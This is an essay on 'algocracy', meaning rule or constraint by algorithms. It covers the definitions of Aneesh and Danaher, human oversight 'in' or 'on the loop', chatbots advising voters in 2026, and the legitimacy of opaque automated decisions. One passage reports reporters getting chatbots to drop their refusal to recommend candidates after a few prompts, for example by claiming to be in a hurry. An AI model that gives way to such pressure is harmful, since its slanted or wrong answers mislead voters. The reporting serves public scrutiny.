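# Algocracy and the spread of AI chatbots in government, schools, religion and private life

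## What "algocracy" means

Algocracy is a system of governance in which computer algorithms structure and constrain what people can do and decide. The word joins "algorithm" to "-cracy", the ending from the Greek for rule that also appears in "democracy" and "bureaucracy". A sociologist brought it into academic use in the early 2000s to describe office work, and philosophers later applied it to the state. Some writers now say that the spread of chatbots and AI companions through schools, public offices, churches and private life is bringing an algocracy about. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how they define the word, which people use for quite different things.

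### Rules, scores and chatbots

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output, such as a recipe or long division. Pew Research Center, in a report on the future of algorithms, observed that web searches, dating sites, phone apps and most financial transactions all run on them. Any society with computers is full of algorithms, so the word alone is nearly useless in an argument about government. The kind of algorithm matters, and so does what an institution does with the result.

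Suppose a benefits office wants to catch fraud. The simplest tool is a fixed rule that a programmer writes in advance, such as flagging every applicant who lives with someone earning more than a certain sum. An official can read the rule and work out why it flagged a given person. She can also see that it will flag some honest applicants and miss some dishonest ones.

To produce a statistical risk score, the office instead gives a program thousands of past cases, each labeled as fraud or not fraud, and the program finds which features correlate with fraud. It then uses those features to score every new applicant. Nobody wrote the scoring rule, and with the more complex methods even the developers may be unable to explain it. Some of the correlations may be accidental. If past fraudsters happened to own cats, for example, owning a cat could raise an applicant's score.

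A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots today, including ChatGPT, run on a large language model. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. An AI companion is a chatbot that people design or use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The definition covers use as well as design because people can confide in general-purpose chatbots too.

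The benefits office could also put a chatbot on its website to answer applicants' questions. The rule and the score produce a flag or a number that the office can use directly in its procedures, while the chatbot writes paragraphs on almost any subject. Two people who ask the same question may get different answers, and an answer can be false even if it reads well. An answer has an effect only when somebody acts on it, or when the office connects the chatbot to other software that can open, close or pay a claim.

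### From Indian programmers to the rule of code

The word "algocracy" comes from a study of outsourcing. *Technologically Coded Authority* (Aneesh, 2002) draws on research done in 1999 and 2000 in New Jersey and in and around Delhi, including about 50 formal interviews and a similar number of informal ones with programmers and executives at some 20 firms. Indian companies were doing software work for American corporations over data links. Aneesh (2006), in the book *Virtual Migration*, uses that term for work done across a border by people who stay in their own country, and contrasts it with "body shopping", in which firms bring the programmers to the United States.

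A manager in New Jersey cannot supervise a worker in Delhi in person, and the two often work for different firms. Aneesh argued that the software through which the work passed did much of what a supervisor used to do. In the 2002 paper he called this algocracy, "the rule of algorithm", and compared it with two older ways of running a workplace, the bureaucratic one, which relies on offices and ranks, and the "panoptic" one, which relies on surveillance. *Global Labor* (2009) compares algocracy with bureaucracy and the market, and later writers took up this version. In it, prices steer people in a market, legal rules steer them in a bureaucracy, and program code steers them in an algocracy.

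His clearest example is a bank teller filling in a form on a screen. The teller cannot type in the wrong part of the form or enter an address where the telephone number goes. On a paper form she could make either mistake, even if there were a rule against it, and a supervisor might scold her or let it pass. The code on the screen makes these mistakes impossible, while a rule only forbids them.

Aneesh was responding to Max Weber, the German sociologist whose early twentieth-century account of bureaucracy is still the standard one. Weber described a system of written rules and specialised offices in which people obey the law rather than individual officials. Such a system needs people to accept that the rules have authority. Aneesh argues that code can work without this acceptance, because it shapes an environment in which people have no other way to do the work, and so nothing to compare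 it with.

The contrast with bureaucracy is less sharp in practice. A form field that accepts only digits will still accept the wrong digits, so the code prevents one kind of mistake, while preventing the rest still depends on rules, training and honesty. People also write the form and can change it. Aneesh acknowledges that algocratic management works alongside bureaucracy without completely replacing it. He also studied employees and contractors, who can in principle find other work, while citizens have no alternative to the tax office.

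### Danaher's definition

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher applied the word, previously used for the workplace, to public decisions. He calls a governance system algocratic when algorithms collect, collate and organise the data on which people typically make decisions, and help to process and communicate that data through the system. The algorithms thereby structure and constrain how people in the system interact with one another, with the data and with the community outside.

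An algorithm can "structure and constrain" decisions in quite ordinary ways. For example, a tax inspector who once chose files from a cabinet might now find a list of forty names on her screen each morning. She may decide all forty cases herself, with great care, but she makes no decision about anyone the algorithm leaves off the list.

Danaher means the term neutrally. He notes that "bureaucracy" and "technocracy" are often pejorative, but "democracy" has the same ending and usually has positive connotations. He thinks algocratic systems can have many merits. In tax collection, for example, revenue agencies are often short of staff, and algorithms can find connections between pools of financial data that inspectors miss. He also argues that such systems threaten the legitimacy of public decisions, but that argument is separate from the definition.

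An algocratic system in Danaher's sense can operate within an ordinary bureaucracy. A tax office that uses an algorithm to select returns still has statutes, ranks and appeals. Danaher mentions that artificial agents might one day take over government and run it for their own ends, but he sets that possibility aside to focus on more mundane systems that already exist. These vary in how closely they involve people. As an example at the automated end, he cites a facial-recognition system that Massachusetts used to revoke driving licences.

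This definition is broad enough to make nearly any modern office algocratic to some degree, because nearly all of them keep their records in software that sorts and presents them. Showing that an institution fits the definition is therefore easy but settles little. It is harder to determine how far the software narrows what people can decide, and whether anyone can bypass it.

In 2016 Danaher was thinking mainly of data-mining, the search for useful patterns in large data sets to explain the past (such as which accounts show signs of fraud) or predict the future (such as which offenders are likely to reoffend). He was not writing about conversational chatbots, but he left the underlying technology open, so a chatbot can qualify. A chatbot that summarises case files for the officials who decide on them clearly qualifies, while one that a citizen asks what to cook for dinner does not qualify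 on that basis alone.

### In, on and out of the loop

People's role in such systems varies, and Danaher describes how much they still do with terms borrowed from the debate over military drones. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon can fire only on her command. She is "on the loop" if it selects targets and fires by itself while she oversees it and can override it. She is "out of the loop" if it acts without any oversight or override.

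He then applies the terms to tax enforcement. With a human in the loop, algorithms select taxpayers for audit only when an official requests it. With a human on the loop, the system constantly searches the data for patterns and automatically issues recommendations, arrest warrants or even court summonses, and officials decide whether to carry them out. With humans out of the loop, the machines do everything.

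The middle version is a little hard to distinguish from the first. If a summons has no effect until an official chooses to serve it, she comes close to approving each one, which is what "in the loop" means for a weapon. But in the first version she begins the inquiry and the software helps, whereas in the middle version the software has already produced a summons with someone's name on it, and she needs a reason to hold it back.

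Her role in the decision may also matter less than it appears to. Danaher distinguishes systems whose reasons a person can explain from systems that rely on factors too complex for people to understand. An official who cannot find out why the program picked a name is poorly placed to question the choice, even if the procedure requires her signature.

### Neighbouring words

Technocracy is rule by technical experts, such as a cabinet of economists and engineers who hold office because of their training, and it does not require computers. It overlaps with algocracy because experts usually design the software, and some people see little difference between the two. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues in the magazine Reason that bureaucracies are already "in effect algorithms created by technocrats", and that automating them merely removes the bureaucrats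 and the paper.

Hughes has a point about fixed rules. A program that rejects applicants above an income limit does what a clerk with a manual would have done. He is less convincing about systems that learn from data, because no technocrat wrote their procedures. A commentary by the broadcaster TRT World draws a similar distinction. In its view, automation continues the project of impersonal administration that Weber described, but learning systems introduce reasoning that officials may be unable to reconstruct. They can also tailor a decision to a neighbourhood or a single person, whereas older administration applied one rule to a broad class of cases. A citizen who wants to know why the office treated her neighbour differently may find that no official made that choice.

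Epistocracy is rule by those who know most. Unlike technocracy, it rests on the principle that superior knowledge is itself a reason to give someone authority, and the knowledge need not be technical. The philosopher David Estlund, whose work Danaher takes as a model, had in mind a stable group of citizens with better judgment in general. Danaher prefers a wider notion that includes any group given the power to decide because it knows better, even if only about a few questions and for a short time. In this sense epistocracy is closely related to algocracy, since people may favour an algorithm for the same reason that others favour a panel of sages. The difference is whether people defer to an algorithm or to other people. If a small group of programmers fully understands the software and uses it to steer everyone else, the system is arguably an epistocracy, even though it looks like an algocracy.

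"Algorithmic regulation" is narrower, and it began as a term of praise. In *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation* (2013), the publisher Tim O'Reilly argued that governments should regulate the way an autopilot or a spam filter works. They should understand the outcome they want, measure in real time whether they are getting it, let algorithms adjust as new data come in, and periodically check that the algorithms are correct. He wanted the law to set goals and officials to constantly update the detailed regulations that serve them, as programmers update code. He also acknowledged risks to privacy and the danger that agencies would use data for purposes other than the original one.

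Academic writers use the phrase "algorithmic regulation" more neutrally. *Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021) defines it as sustained, intentional attempts to use algorithmic decision-making to influence behaviour or manage risk. This definition excludes social order that algorithms and data produce without anyone planning it, but algocracy can include it. For example, millions of people might fall into the habit of asking the same few chatbots how to vote or whether to divorce, without anyone having set out to regulate them. This would not be algorithmic regulation, but it might be algocracy if the habit came to limit what they could decide.

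### Three senses of the word

In its most dramatic sense, algocracy means that computers hold the final authority that ministers, judges and parliaments hold now. Summaries of the academic work sometimes come close to this sense. Pew Research Center credits Aneesh with foreseeing algorithms "taking over public and private activities" and replacing bureaucratic hierarchies, but he claimed much less. Real cases are hard to find. Albania's government has given a digital assistant called Diella a formal role in public procurement, and a small Japanese party has announced that an AI will lead it. TRT World points out that Diella remains a supervised workflow tool, and that the Japanese party has no seats in the national legislature and must still name a human representative for its official filings.

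In the scholarly sense, which Aneesh and Danaher share, "algocracy" means that algorithms structure what people can do and decide. Ministers may stay in office and officials may sign every letter, but a government is still an algocracy if software fixes the options open to them or to the citizens they deal with.

"Algocracy" also has a looser sense that covers everyday reliance on machines, as when a student asks a chatbot what to think of a poem or a widower talks to an AI companion every evening. The extreme form of this reliance is deference, which means acting on a system's output without judging the matter oneself. It is odd to call such reliance governance, since no code prevents the student from asking a teacher instead. But reliance can become a constraint if, for example, a public office closes its counter and people who once chose to use its chatbot now have to.

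The claim that chatbots are bringing about an algocracy could thus be false in the first sense, true of some institutions in the second and true of a great many people in the third. Evidence that it is true in one sense does not show that it is true in another. For example, a survey of how many teenagers confide in AI companions is evidence about reliance, not about whether a program decides who gets a pension.

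## The claim about chatbots, step by step

The claim that AI is bringing about an algocracy appears mostly in magazines, podcasts and opinion columns. People across the political spectrum make it, though they agree on little else.

### Who makes the claim

One of the fullest versions of the claim is *Vladavina algoritama i bez pomoći korumpiranih političara vodi u svijet bez izbora*, published by the Croatian business weekly Lider in early 2026. The title means roughly that the rule of algorithms leads to a world without choice, even without help from corrupt politicians. The article describes Albania's Diella as an AI minister that decides on billions of euros of public contracts. It also discusses Uber drivers and Amazon warehouse workers, who answer to an app rather than a manager, and borrows the term "algoarchy" from Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia. The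 article argues that liberal democracy depends on friction, such as a court blocking a decision or an official asking for more reasons. It says an algorithm removes that friction because it never refuses an order.

In *Flocking to the Algorithmic State*, published in the conservative American magazine The New American, Terrell (2026) calls the algorithm "cheaper than a civil servant, faster than a judge, and unaccountable". Mavropoulos, a Greek critic of neoliberalism, reaches a similar view from the other side of politics, writing in *The Algorithm of Democracy and the Democracy of Algorithms* that algorithms already assess teachers and pupils, approve loans and determine court sentences.

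A commentary on the Russian site APN groups Albania's minister and the Japanese party's AI leader with a psychologist character with more than 200 million interactions on the platform Character.AI, and a "digital imam" that Muslim authorities in Bashkortostan plan to add to their app. The author sees AI leading and people following in all four cases, and suspects that rulers could hide behind an AI leader. The podcast Geopolitics & Empire goes further and connects algocracy with world government, an "AI religion" and prophecies in the Book of Revelation.

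These pieces show that people make the claim, but they are poor evidence that it is true. Lider's account of Diella is hard to reconcile with TRT World's, in which Diella is a supervised workflow tool. The mufti who announced the digital imam said it would handle everyday questions and leave the difficult ones to human clergy. Many of the examples are risk scores and work apps, not chatbots.

More careful writers make narrower claims. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025) argue that AI already partly governs us, because it has entered the executive, the legislature and the courts, "largely without our notice or consent". They see a gradual change in government rather than a single AI overlord. The historian Jill Lepore likewise describes an "artificial state" that is still unfinished, according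 to Avi Blizovsky (2026) in the Hebrew article *Democracy in Danger*.

El Economista's column on chatbots, *¿Quién le susurra al oído a tu chatbot?* (2026), warns of a "techno-authoritarian" drift in liberal democracies. Facebook and Google chose which articles to show people, whereas a chatbot combines articles into one answer that seems reliable, which makes undue influence harder to see. The column's main concern is that a handful of companies will control what a large part of the population learns. De Alencar (2025), in *AI Emotional Dependency and the Quiet Erosion of Democratic Life*, adds that AI companions may weaken public deliberation.

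### The five-step argument

Schneier and Sanders write about government, El Economista's columnist about information, and de Alencar about companionship. Getting from these claims to an algocracy takes several more premises, which the following argument supplies. It is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any one author.

1. Chatbots are spreading through private life and through the institutions that govern, teach and guide people.
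2. People there defer to them.
3. Deference gives the systems effective authority.
4. This authority escapes the participation and understanding that legitimate rule needs.
5. Together these shifts make a form of government.

The spread of chatbots is the easiest part of the claim to establish, at least in private life. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter used them every day. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) reports that 72 percent of teenagers have used an AI companion, although that figure includes anyone who has tried one.

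However, people can use a chatbot without deferring to it. Someone might ask one about a rash and then call a doctor, for example, so the second step needs its own evidence. The third is a different kind of step, because it goes from a fact about people's habits to a claim about power. The fourth is a philosophical claim about what makes rule legitimate, and it applies only to things that rule, not to things people merely consult, such as cookbooks.

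Even if the first four steps are true of many separate uses, the fifth may not follow. Most patients defer to their doctors, yet doctors do not govern the country. A defender can answer that many small losses of control may add up, as in the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment. But this requires chatbots to have some authority in at least some of these uses, so the answer depends heavily on the third step.

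### Advice, influence, delegated decisions and binding authority

Suppose a woman with a bad back asks a chatbot whether she qualifies for a disability benefit. The chatbot gives her advice, which she compares with the official guidance before deciding whether to claim.

Now suppose the chatbot describes the application as long and usually hopeless, and she gives up on the idea without quite knowing why. This is influence, meaning the output changed what she did, whether or not she weighed it. Advice often has influence, but so do things nobody would call advice, such as the order of search results.

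If she does apply, the benefits office may let a program decide her claim, either officially or because the staff approve whatever it recommends. This is a delegated decision. The office can delegate it because it has binding authority, the right to make decisions that people must obey or cannot avoid. A delegated decision binds people only if the institution could already bind them. For example, when a music service lets an algorithm choose the next song, the listener can skip it.

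Five questions help to tell these apart: whether the person can refuse the output, leave and get what she needs elsewhere, learn the reasons, appeal, and find a human who is responsible. The first two help show whether anything has power over her, and the other three whether that power is accountable. A horoscope offers no reasons and no appeal, but it has no authority over anyone because readers can ignore it. A court's judgment is very hard to refuse or escape, but it can still be legitimate because the judge gives reasons and a higher court can overturn the judgment.

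### Signs, barriers and navigation apps

Lider explains algocracy by comparing a road sign with a physical barrier. A driver who sees a "no left turn" sign can still turn left and risk a fine. If a barrier blocks the road, she cannot turn. Lider thinks bureaucracy works like the sign, because it relies on people's consent to the rules, while algocracy works like the barrier. Lider concludes that people cannot rebel where they have no choice.

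The comparison captures Aneesh's point about code, but it confuses constraint with authority. The sign has binding authority even though it physically stops nobody, while a fallen tree stops everybody without having any authority. If the council put up the barrier, the driver can ask the council why, object to it and vote against the councillors, so the driver still has plenty of room to rebel. The barrier is worrying if nobody will admit to putting it there, or if nobody can move it.

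A driver in a strange city may follow a navigation app turn by turn without looking at a map or knowing why it chose one street over another. She defers to it almost completely, but she can ignore it, switch it off or ask a passer-by, and the only penalty is that she may arrive late. The app strongly influences her route but has no authority over her.

But if she drives for a delivery firm that docks her pay whenever she leaves the suggested route, she can't freely refuse it, even though the software and the route are the same. The authority comes from the firm, which controls her wages. Lider's examples of Uber drivers and Amazon workers are of this kind, and they support the third step better than the ordinary motorist does.

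### Voters who asked a chatbot

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, some voters asked chatbots how to fill in their ballots. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes how Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in California, faced 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded his ballot to Claude, asked which candidates fitted his values and finished in under half an hour. Rikki Powers in Baltimore spent an hour, down from probably 20 hours last time, and checked some of the links. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, gave a chatbot a video of a school board forum and then checked his choices with friends who knew local politics better.

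Siebelink comes closest to deferring to the chatbot, but even he supplied the values himself. Rand was clearly taking advice. Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, is somewhere in between. He asked ChatGPT for the most libertarian candidate, got a name, and admitted that he felt "a bit lazy" and wasn't sure everything was correct.

CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that between 8 and 40 percent of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey. These figures include people who only looked up a polling place, so they are a poor measure of how much people defer to AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *36% of Participants Used AI to Choose Senate Candidates* (2026) describes a Yale study of about 2,500 people who use chatbots at least weekly, 36 percent of whom asked for help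 choosing Senate candidates. The study left out people who rarely or never use chatbots.

Whether the chatbots recommended a candidate depended on how people asked. In the Princeton audit, 160 ChatGPT users in five states used their own accounts to ask it set questions, such as whom to vote for if they cared most about the cost of living. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers. The Yale participants held longer conversations, and after they shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 percent of chats and Claude in 40 percent.

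A test by reporters in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) helps explain the gap. At first, all five chatbots they tried declined to recommend anyone. After two or three prompts, including one in which the user claimed to be in a hurry, all but Gemini listed candidates who matched the user's stated preferences. A chatbot's answer to a single question is therefore a poor guide to what it will tell a persistent voter.

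The restraint also weakened after the vote. About a week later, the Princeton team asked whom people should have voted for, and ChatGPT named a candidate as a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) notes that the question's past tense might explain the change, as might the end of the election.

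These results show what chatbots answered, not how anyone voted afterwards. But even a voter who copies a chatbot's list straight onto her ballot is free to refuse any name on it, consult a newspaper or another chatbot, or leave the race blank. She cannot appeal against the list, but she hardly needs to, because it has no effect until she marks the ballot herself.

She has less success finding reasons and somebody responsible. She can ask for sources, but AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, as the researcher Rafael Batista points out in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes the companies' own rules, such as Anthropic's aim of "political even-handedness". A voter can hold a company to such a promise only loosely, and NPR found that Microsoft and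 Elon Musk's SpaceX had published no election policy.

Some influence is also hard to refuse because people do not notice it. The Princeton researchers found that when ChatGPT's memory of past conversations was switched on, its answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary. The shift was small and came from what the answers emphasised rather than from open recommendations. A voter would need to compare several versions of the same answer to detect the slant, so she cannot easily discount it.

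Chatbots can harm people without having any authority over them. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9 percent of chatbot answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Anthropic objected that part of the testing used a developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers replied that their own comparison with the web version gave similar results. A voter who misses the deadline loses her vote because the state's date is binding, whatever date the chatbot gave.

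A better argument for seeing authority here is that a vote is a small share of power over other people, so a voter who defers to a chatbot is deferring about their affairs as well as her own. If most voters copied their ballots from one chatbot, its answers would in effect determine who governs, even though each voter remained free to ignore them. The company that trained it, or a government that could put pressure on the company, would then have enormous power. The Present Age's *Trusting Chatbots with Our Ballots (At the Worst Possible Moment)* (2026) focuses on the worry about government pressure.

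This would require masses of people to defer to chatbots in roughly the same direction, and the evidence so far does not show that. When the research studio Convovo forced two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races, Grok 4.7 named Republicans in 92 percent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97 percent. The two named the same candidate in fewer than 10 percent of races, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). The study used the developer interface, and the consumer apps at first declined to answer the same question. Still, the votes of people who deferred to these two models would mostly cancel out. That would be bad for deliberation, but it would not be rule by a single system.

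Chatbots should also be compared with what voters would otherwise do. In the New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, the Columbia political scientist Yamil Velez notes that most voters are unlikely to spend hours in the county clerk's office. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* says voter guides can raise participation, but people who know little about politics are the least likely to use them. A chatbot might reach some of these people. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), Beth Simone Noveck of Northeastern University recommends using a chatbot to question one's own views, not to make the decision.

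### The clerk who always accepts the score

Suppose the benefits office gives a clerk a fraud score for each claim. Under the rules, she makes the decision and the score is only advice. In practice, she stops the payment whenever the score is high, and she has never overruled it.

The clerk could refuse the score, but it settles the matter for the applicant, who cannot refuse the decision or take his claim to a rival benefits office. The clerk may not know the reasons for the score, so she may be unable to explain it to him. He may have a right of appeal, but it helps him little if the next official defers to the same score. The third step holds here because the clerk's deference has turned advice into a delegated decision, backed by the office's binding authority.

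Her record of agreement does not prove this by itself, because a clerk who examines every file may also agree with accurate scores nearly all the time. The office could test whether she would notice a bad score by slipping some plainly wrong ones into her pile. Her signature is a formality if she approves those as well.

In this case, the staff defer to the score and the applicant bears the result. He may distrust computers or know nothing about the score, but that makes no difference to his claim. An institution can therefore become an algocracy without any public enthusiasm for AI, as long as its own staff defer. This makes surveys of public trust in chatbots weak evidence about who decides on benefits.

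### Two meanings of "authority"

The third step seems more plausible than it should because "authority" has two meanings, which the phrase "effective authority" makes easy to confuse. People have reason to believe a historian who is an authority on Byzantium, but they have to obey a judge, who is in authority. Someone who trusts a chatbot treats it as an authority in the historian's sense. The chatbot gains a power like the judge's only through something more, such as an office that adopts its outputs as decisions or an employer who punishes people for ignoring them.

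A defender of the argument could reply that this is too legalistic. Habits can constrain people even when no one gives an order, and people who forget how to do something without a chatbot have little freedom to refuse it. This is a fair point, and it makes the ability to stop using chatbots more important than it first seems. Some voters told NPR that the decline of local media had left them with fewer ways to learn about minor races. That decline may lead more people to use chatbots, even if chatbots did not cause it. A voter in a county without a newspaper can still reject a chatbot's suggestion for the county commission, but she may then have little other information.

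## Why rule by algorithm might be illegitimate

The fourth step of the argument about chatbots is that they exercise authority without the participation and understanding that legitimate rule needs. This idea comes largely from Danaher's 2016 article, which covers only decisions with binding authority.

Legitimacy gives a tax office the right to the money it demands. A protection racket can demand the same sum, and might even spend it better, but it has no right to it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with what political philosophers have written about it. Danaher is an exception, since he starts from the main theories of what makes a procedure legitimate.

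### Good results and fair procedures

Pure instrumentalists, in Danaher's terms, judge a procedure only by its results, such as less crime or greater well-being. Pure proceduralists doubt that anyone can identify the best result in advance, so they judge a procedure by its own virtues, such as whether the people it affects can understand it and contribute to it. On mixed accounts, both the results and the procedure's own virtues matter.

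Danaher favours a mixed account because accounts based only on results or only on procedure have consequences that few people would accept. The first would let a court treat witnesses cruelly as long as this made its verdicts more accurate, and the second would make a respectful process legitimate even if it clearly led to a terrible decision. An instrumentalist could reply that a witness's suffering is itself a bad result, and Danaher grants that the line between outcome and procedure is fuzzy. A mixed account counts the suffering whether it is classed as part of the outcome or part of the procedure.

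A pure instrumentalist would have little reason to object to a program that made better decisions than officials do, even if people couldn't understand it. On a mixed account, people's inability to understand the program counts against it, but better results might outweigh that.

### Hidden data and opaque reasons

Many complaints about government algorithms involve privacy. Danaher uses the term "hiddenness concern" for the worry that systems collect and use people's data covertly and without their consent. Courts have taken this concern seriously. In 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to store customer data for up to two years.

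His own concern is opacity, which arises when the people affected by a decision procedure cannot understand its reasons. Suppose an applicant for a benefit agrees to let the office consult a full list of her records, and the office feeds them into a program whose scoring nobody can explain. The decision is opaque even though the office has hidden nothing from her. If the office instead kept a secret list of foreign trips and refused anyone who had made more than five, the rule would be hidden but easy to understand once leaked. Stricter privacy law would help with the secret list but do little about the score nobody can explain.

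### Estlund and rule by the wise

Danaher models his argument on one that David Estlund discusses, about whether the people who know most should rule. In Danaher's version it runs as follows:

1. There are outcomes, independent of the procedure, by which people should judge whether a public decision procedure is legitimate.
2. In any society, some people know better than others how to reach those outcomes.
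3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.
4. Therefore procedures are more likely to be legitimate when authority is concentrated in an elite with superior knowledge.

Some defenders of democracy reject the first premise because they think political questions have no true answers. Others reject the second and hold that political wisdom is evenly spread. In his 1993 essay *Making truth safe for democracy*, Estlund considers both replies too controversial to rely on. He instead attacks the argument's assumption that enough of the people without the knowledge can recognise those who have it, asking "Who will know the knowers?" A car owner can recognise a good mechanic by past success because everyone agrees that a car should run smoothly. But people disagree about the goals of politics, so reasonable citizens will also disagree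 about who the experts are.

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that people who know more have a right to rule. A doctor may know best, but her right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen criticises Estlund's position, which he summarises as the view that experts may not rule people who can reasonably dispute their expertise.

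Danaher adapts Estlund's argument by setting aside suspicion of the elite and concentrating on the requirement that a procedure's reasons be accessible and comprehensible to the people it affects. With algorithms, these are separate objections, because people can have grounds to trust a program they don't understand. A tax office could test an audit program by checking whether the returns it picks contain more unpaid tax than those its inspectors pick. Citizens could then recognise that the program is good at finding unpaid tax without understanding how it works, much as they recognise a good mechanic. But the test can't show whether the office should pursue many small evaders or a few large ones, and people who reject the program's goal have no reason to regard it as an expert.

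### Danaher's argument and the warehouse

Danaher's own argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for both.
3. Therefore reliance on algocratic systems threatens the legitimacy of decision-making procedures.

Danaher expects the threat to grow gradually. Governments adopt the first systems because they are faster or more accurate than people, and these are fairly easy to understand. Later systems are more complex, and officials defer to them because the results are good. Danaher borrows an image from the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who describes people caught in "invisible barbed wire". They believe that the systems make them healthier and freer, but have no clear idea how.

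His main example is an Amazon warehouse. A traditional warehouse keeps books with books and furniture with furniture, so a new worker can quickly learn where things are. Amazon's "chaotic storage" system instead gives each item a barcode and puts it wherever there is shelf space, which may leave a novel next to a frying pan. This wastes less and moves stock faster, but nobody can remember where everything is, so an algorithm has to plot the worker's route for each order. She knows the system's purpose and may even approve of it, but she can't find the items without it.

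The example shows how people can lose their understanding of a place while still working in it. It shows less about legitimacy, because a warehouse operator has no duty to give staff a say in where goods are stored. The worker can also confirm that the system works by walking to the shelf and looking. A man whom a program wrongly flags for tax evasion has no such direct way to check the system, and he can't leave it the way a worker can quit a job.

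Danaher's conclusion is also more modest than the phrase "rule by algorithm" suggests. Participation can be limited to different degrees, so his premises support a threat to legitimacy rather than its complete loss. His first premise, however, seems too strong for someone with a mixed account of legitimacy. It makes comprehension a strict requirement, but if good results can partly make up for a poor procedure, comprehension is one consideration to weigh among others. Danaher treats it that way when he considers what governments should do.

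### How much people need to understand

Danaher thinks that a state that respects its citizens as moral equals cannot coerce them using a program they know only in general terms. They need to be able to examine and criticise the factors that the program uses, though they don't need every technical detail. If a tax office announced only that its program selects the people most likely to be evading tax, citizens would know roughly what the program is for, as Amazon's workers do with their system, but not which factors it uses.

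He sees three obstacles. Companies protect their programs as trade secrets, and agencies keep theirs secret so that people can't game them. When a program learns from data, even its developers often cannot tell why it produced a result. Each new program also runs on top of others that different teams wrote, so someone who understood one part might still not understand the output. Lawmakers could reduce the secrecy if they were willing to take on the interests behind it, but the other two obstacles would remain.

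The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, asks what sort of explanation would give citizens power. One popular proposal is the counterfactual explanation, from which a person learns what would have changed the result. Someone refused a residence permit might learn that she would have received it with more money in the bank. This is easy to understand and act on, but she doesn't learn whether the rule is sensible, and it can give the state a new hold over her life. Pamuk imagines a child protection program advising parents to move house or quit alcohol if they want to keep their child. They would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them.

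Publishing the technical details has a different drawback. Developers often explain a complex model by building a simpler one that imitates it, and laypeople cannot judge how good the imitation is. They need experts to interpret it, often from the company that made the system. Pamuk would instead require officials to justify the whole system in public by saying what it is for, which errors they chose to tolerate, and who gains and loses from it.

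Her best example is from 2020, when the British government cancelled exams and used an algorithm to assign A-level grades. Almost 40 percent of students received lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. It would have been useless to tell one of them which inputs would have raised her grade. The public learned much more from the government's explanation that it had wanted to curb grade inflation and keep results in line with past averages. People could connect these choices to the students who lost out. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

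Pamuk notes that the A-level program did not learn from data, so it was easier to explain than many newer systems. But her proposal concerns the choices people make about a system, which they can explain even if they cannot explain the model itself. Such explanations seem close to the middle level of understanding that Danaher wants. They serve the public better than the individual, though, because a student who accepts that curbing grade inflation was a reasonable aim may still want to know why she got a C.

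### Officials, experts and juries

Whether algorithms limit comprehension depends on what they are compared with, and people are hard to understand too. A caseworker who turns down a claim may not know her real reasons, and may send a form letter that explains nothing. Few citizens could follow the calculations behind an interest rate. Danaher accepts that people already defer to experts for much of public life, but regards this as a compromise they should end if they can. He also fears data-mining will widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

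The jury is a harder case for him. Juries in England and the United States normally give no reasons for a criminal verdict, so defendants may never learn why they were convicted. Yet Estlund uses the jury trial as his model of legitimate authority. He thinks a verdict can bind people even when it is wrong, because evidence, cross-examination and joint deliberation tend to produce correct verdicts, and because the procedure is acceptable to all reasonable points of view. If an algorithm had a similar record and similarly broad acceptance, it is hard to see why Estlund's theory would exclude it just for being opaque.

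But a defendant takes part in the trial, which partly makes up for the jury not explaining its verdict. He hears the evidence against him, and his lawyer can question the witnesses. An applicant whose records go into a fraud-detection program typically does neither. A government that cannot explain its program might therefore do more for legitimacy by giving her a proper hearing than by sending her a technical report.

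Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies to Danaher that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of rulers' obligations to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so in his view critics need a new basis for calling them illegitimate.

This is a serious problem for an argument against a system with no human rulers. It matters less when a benefits office buys a program, because the office still has obligations even if the program has none. If the law requires the office to give applicants reasons, it must do so even when the software can't supply them.

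### Chatbots that explain themselves

Unlike a program that only produces a score, a chatbot can write a letter explaining to an applicant why she did not qualify, then answer her questions in her preferred language. This can solve the problem of comprehension only if the letter gives the reasons that actually produced the decision.

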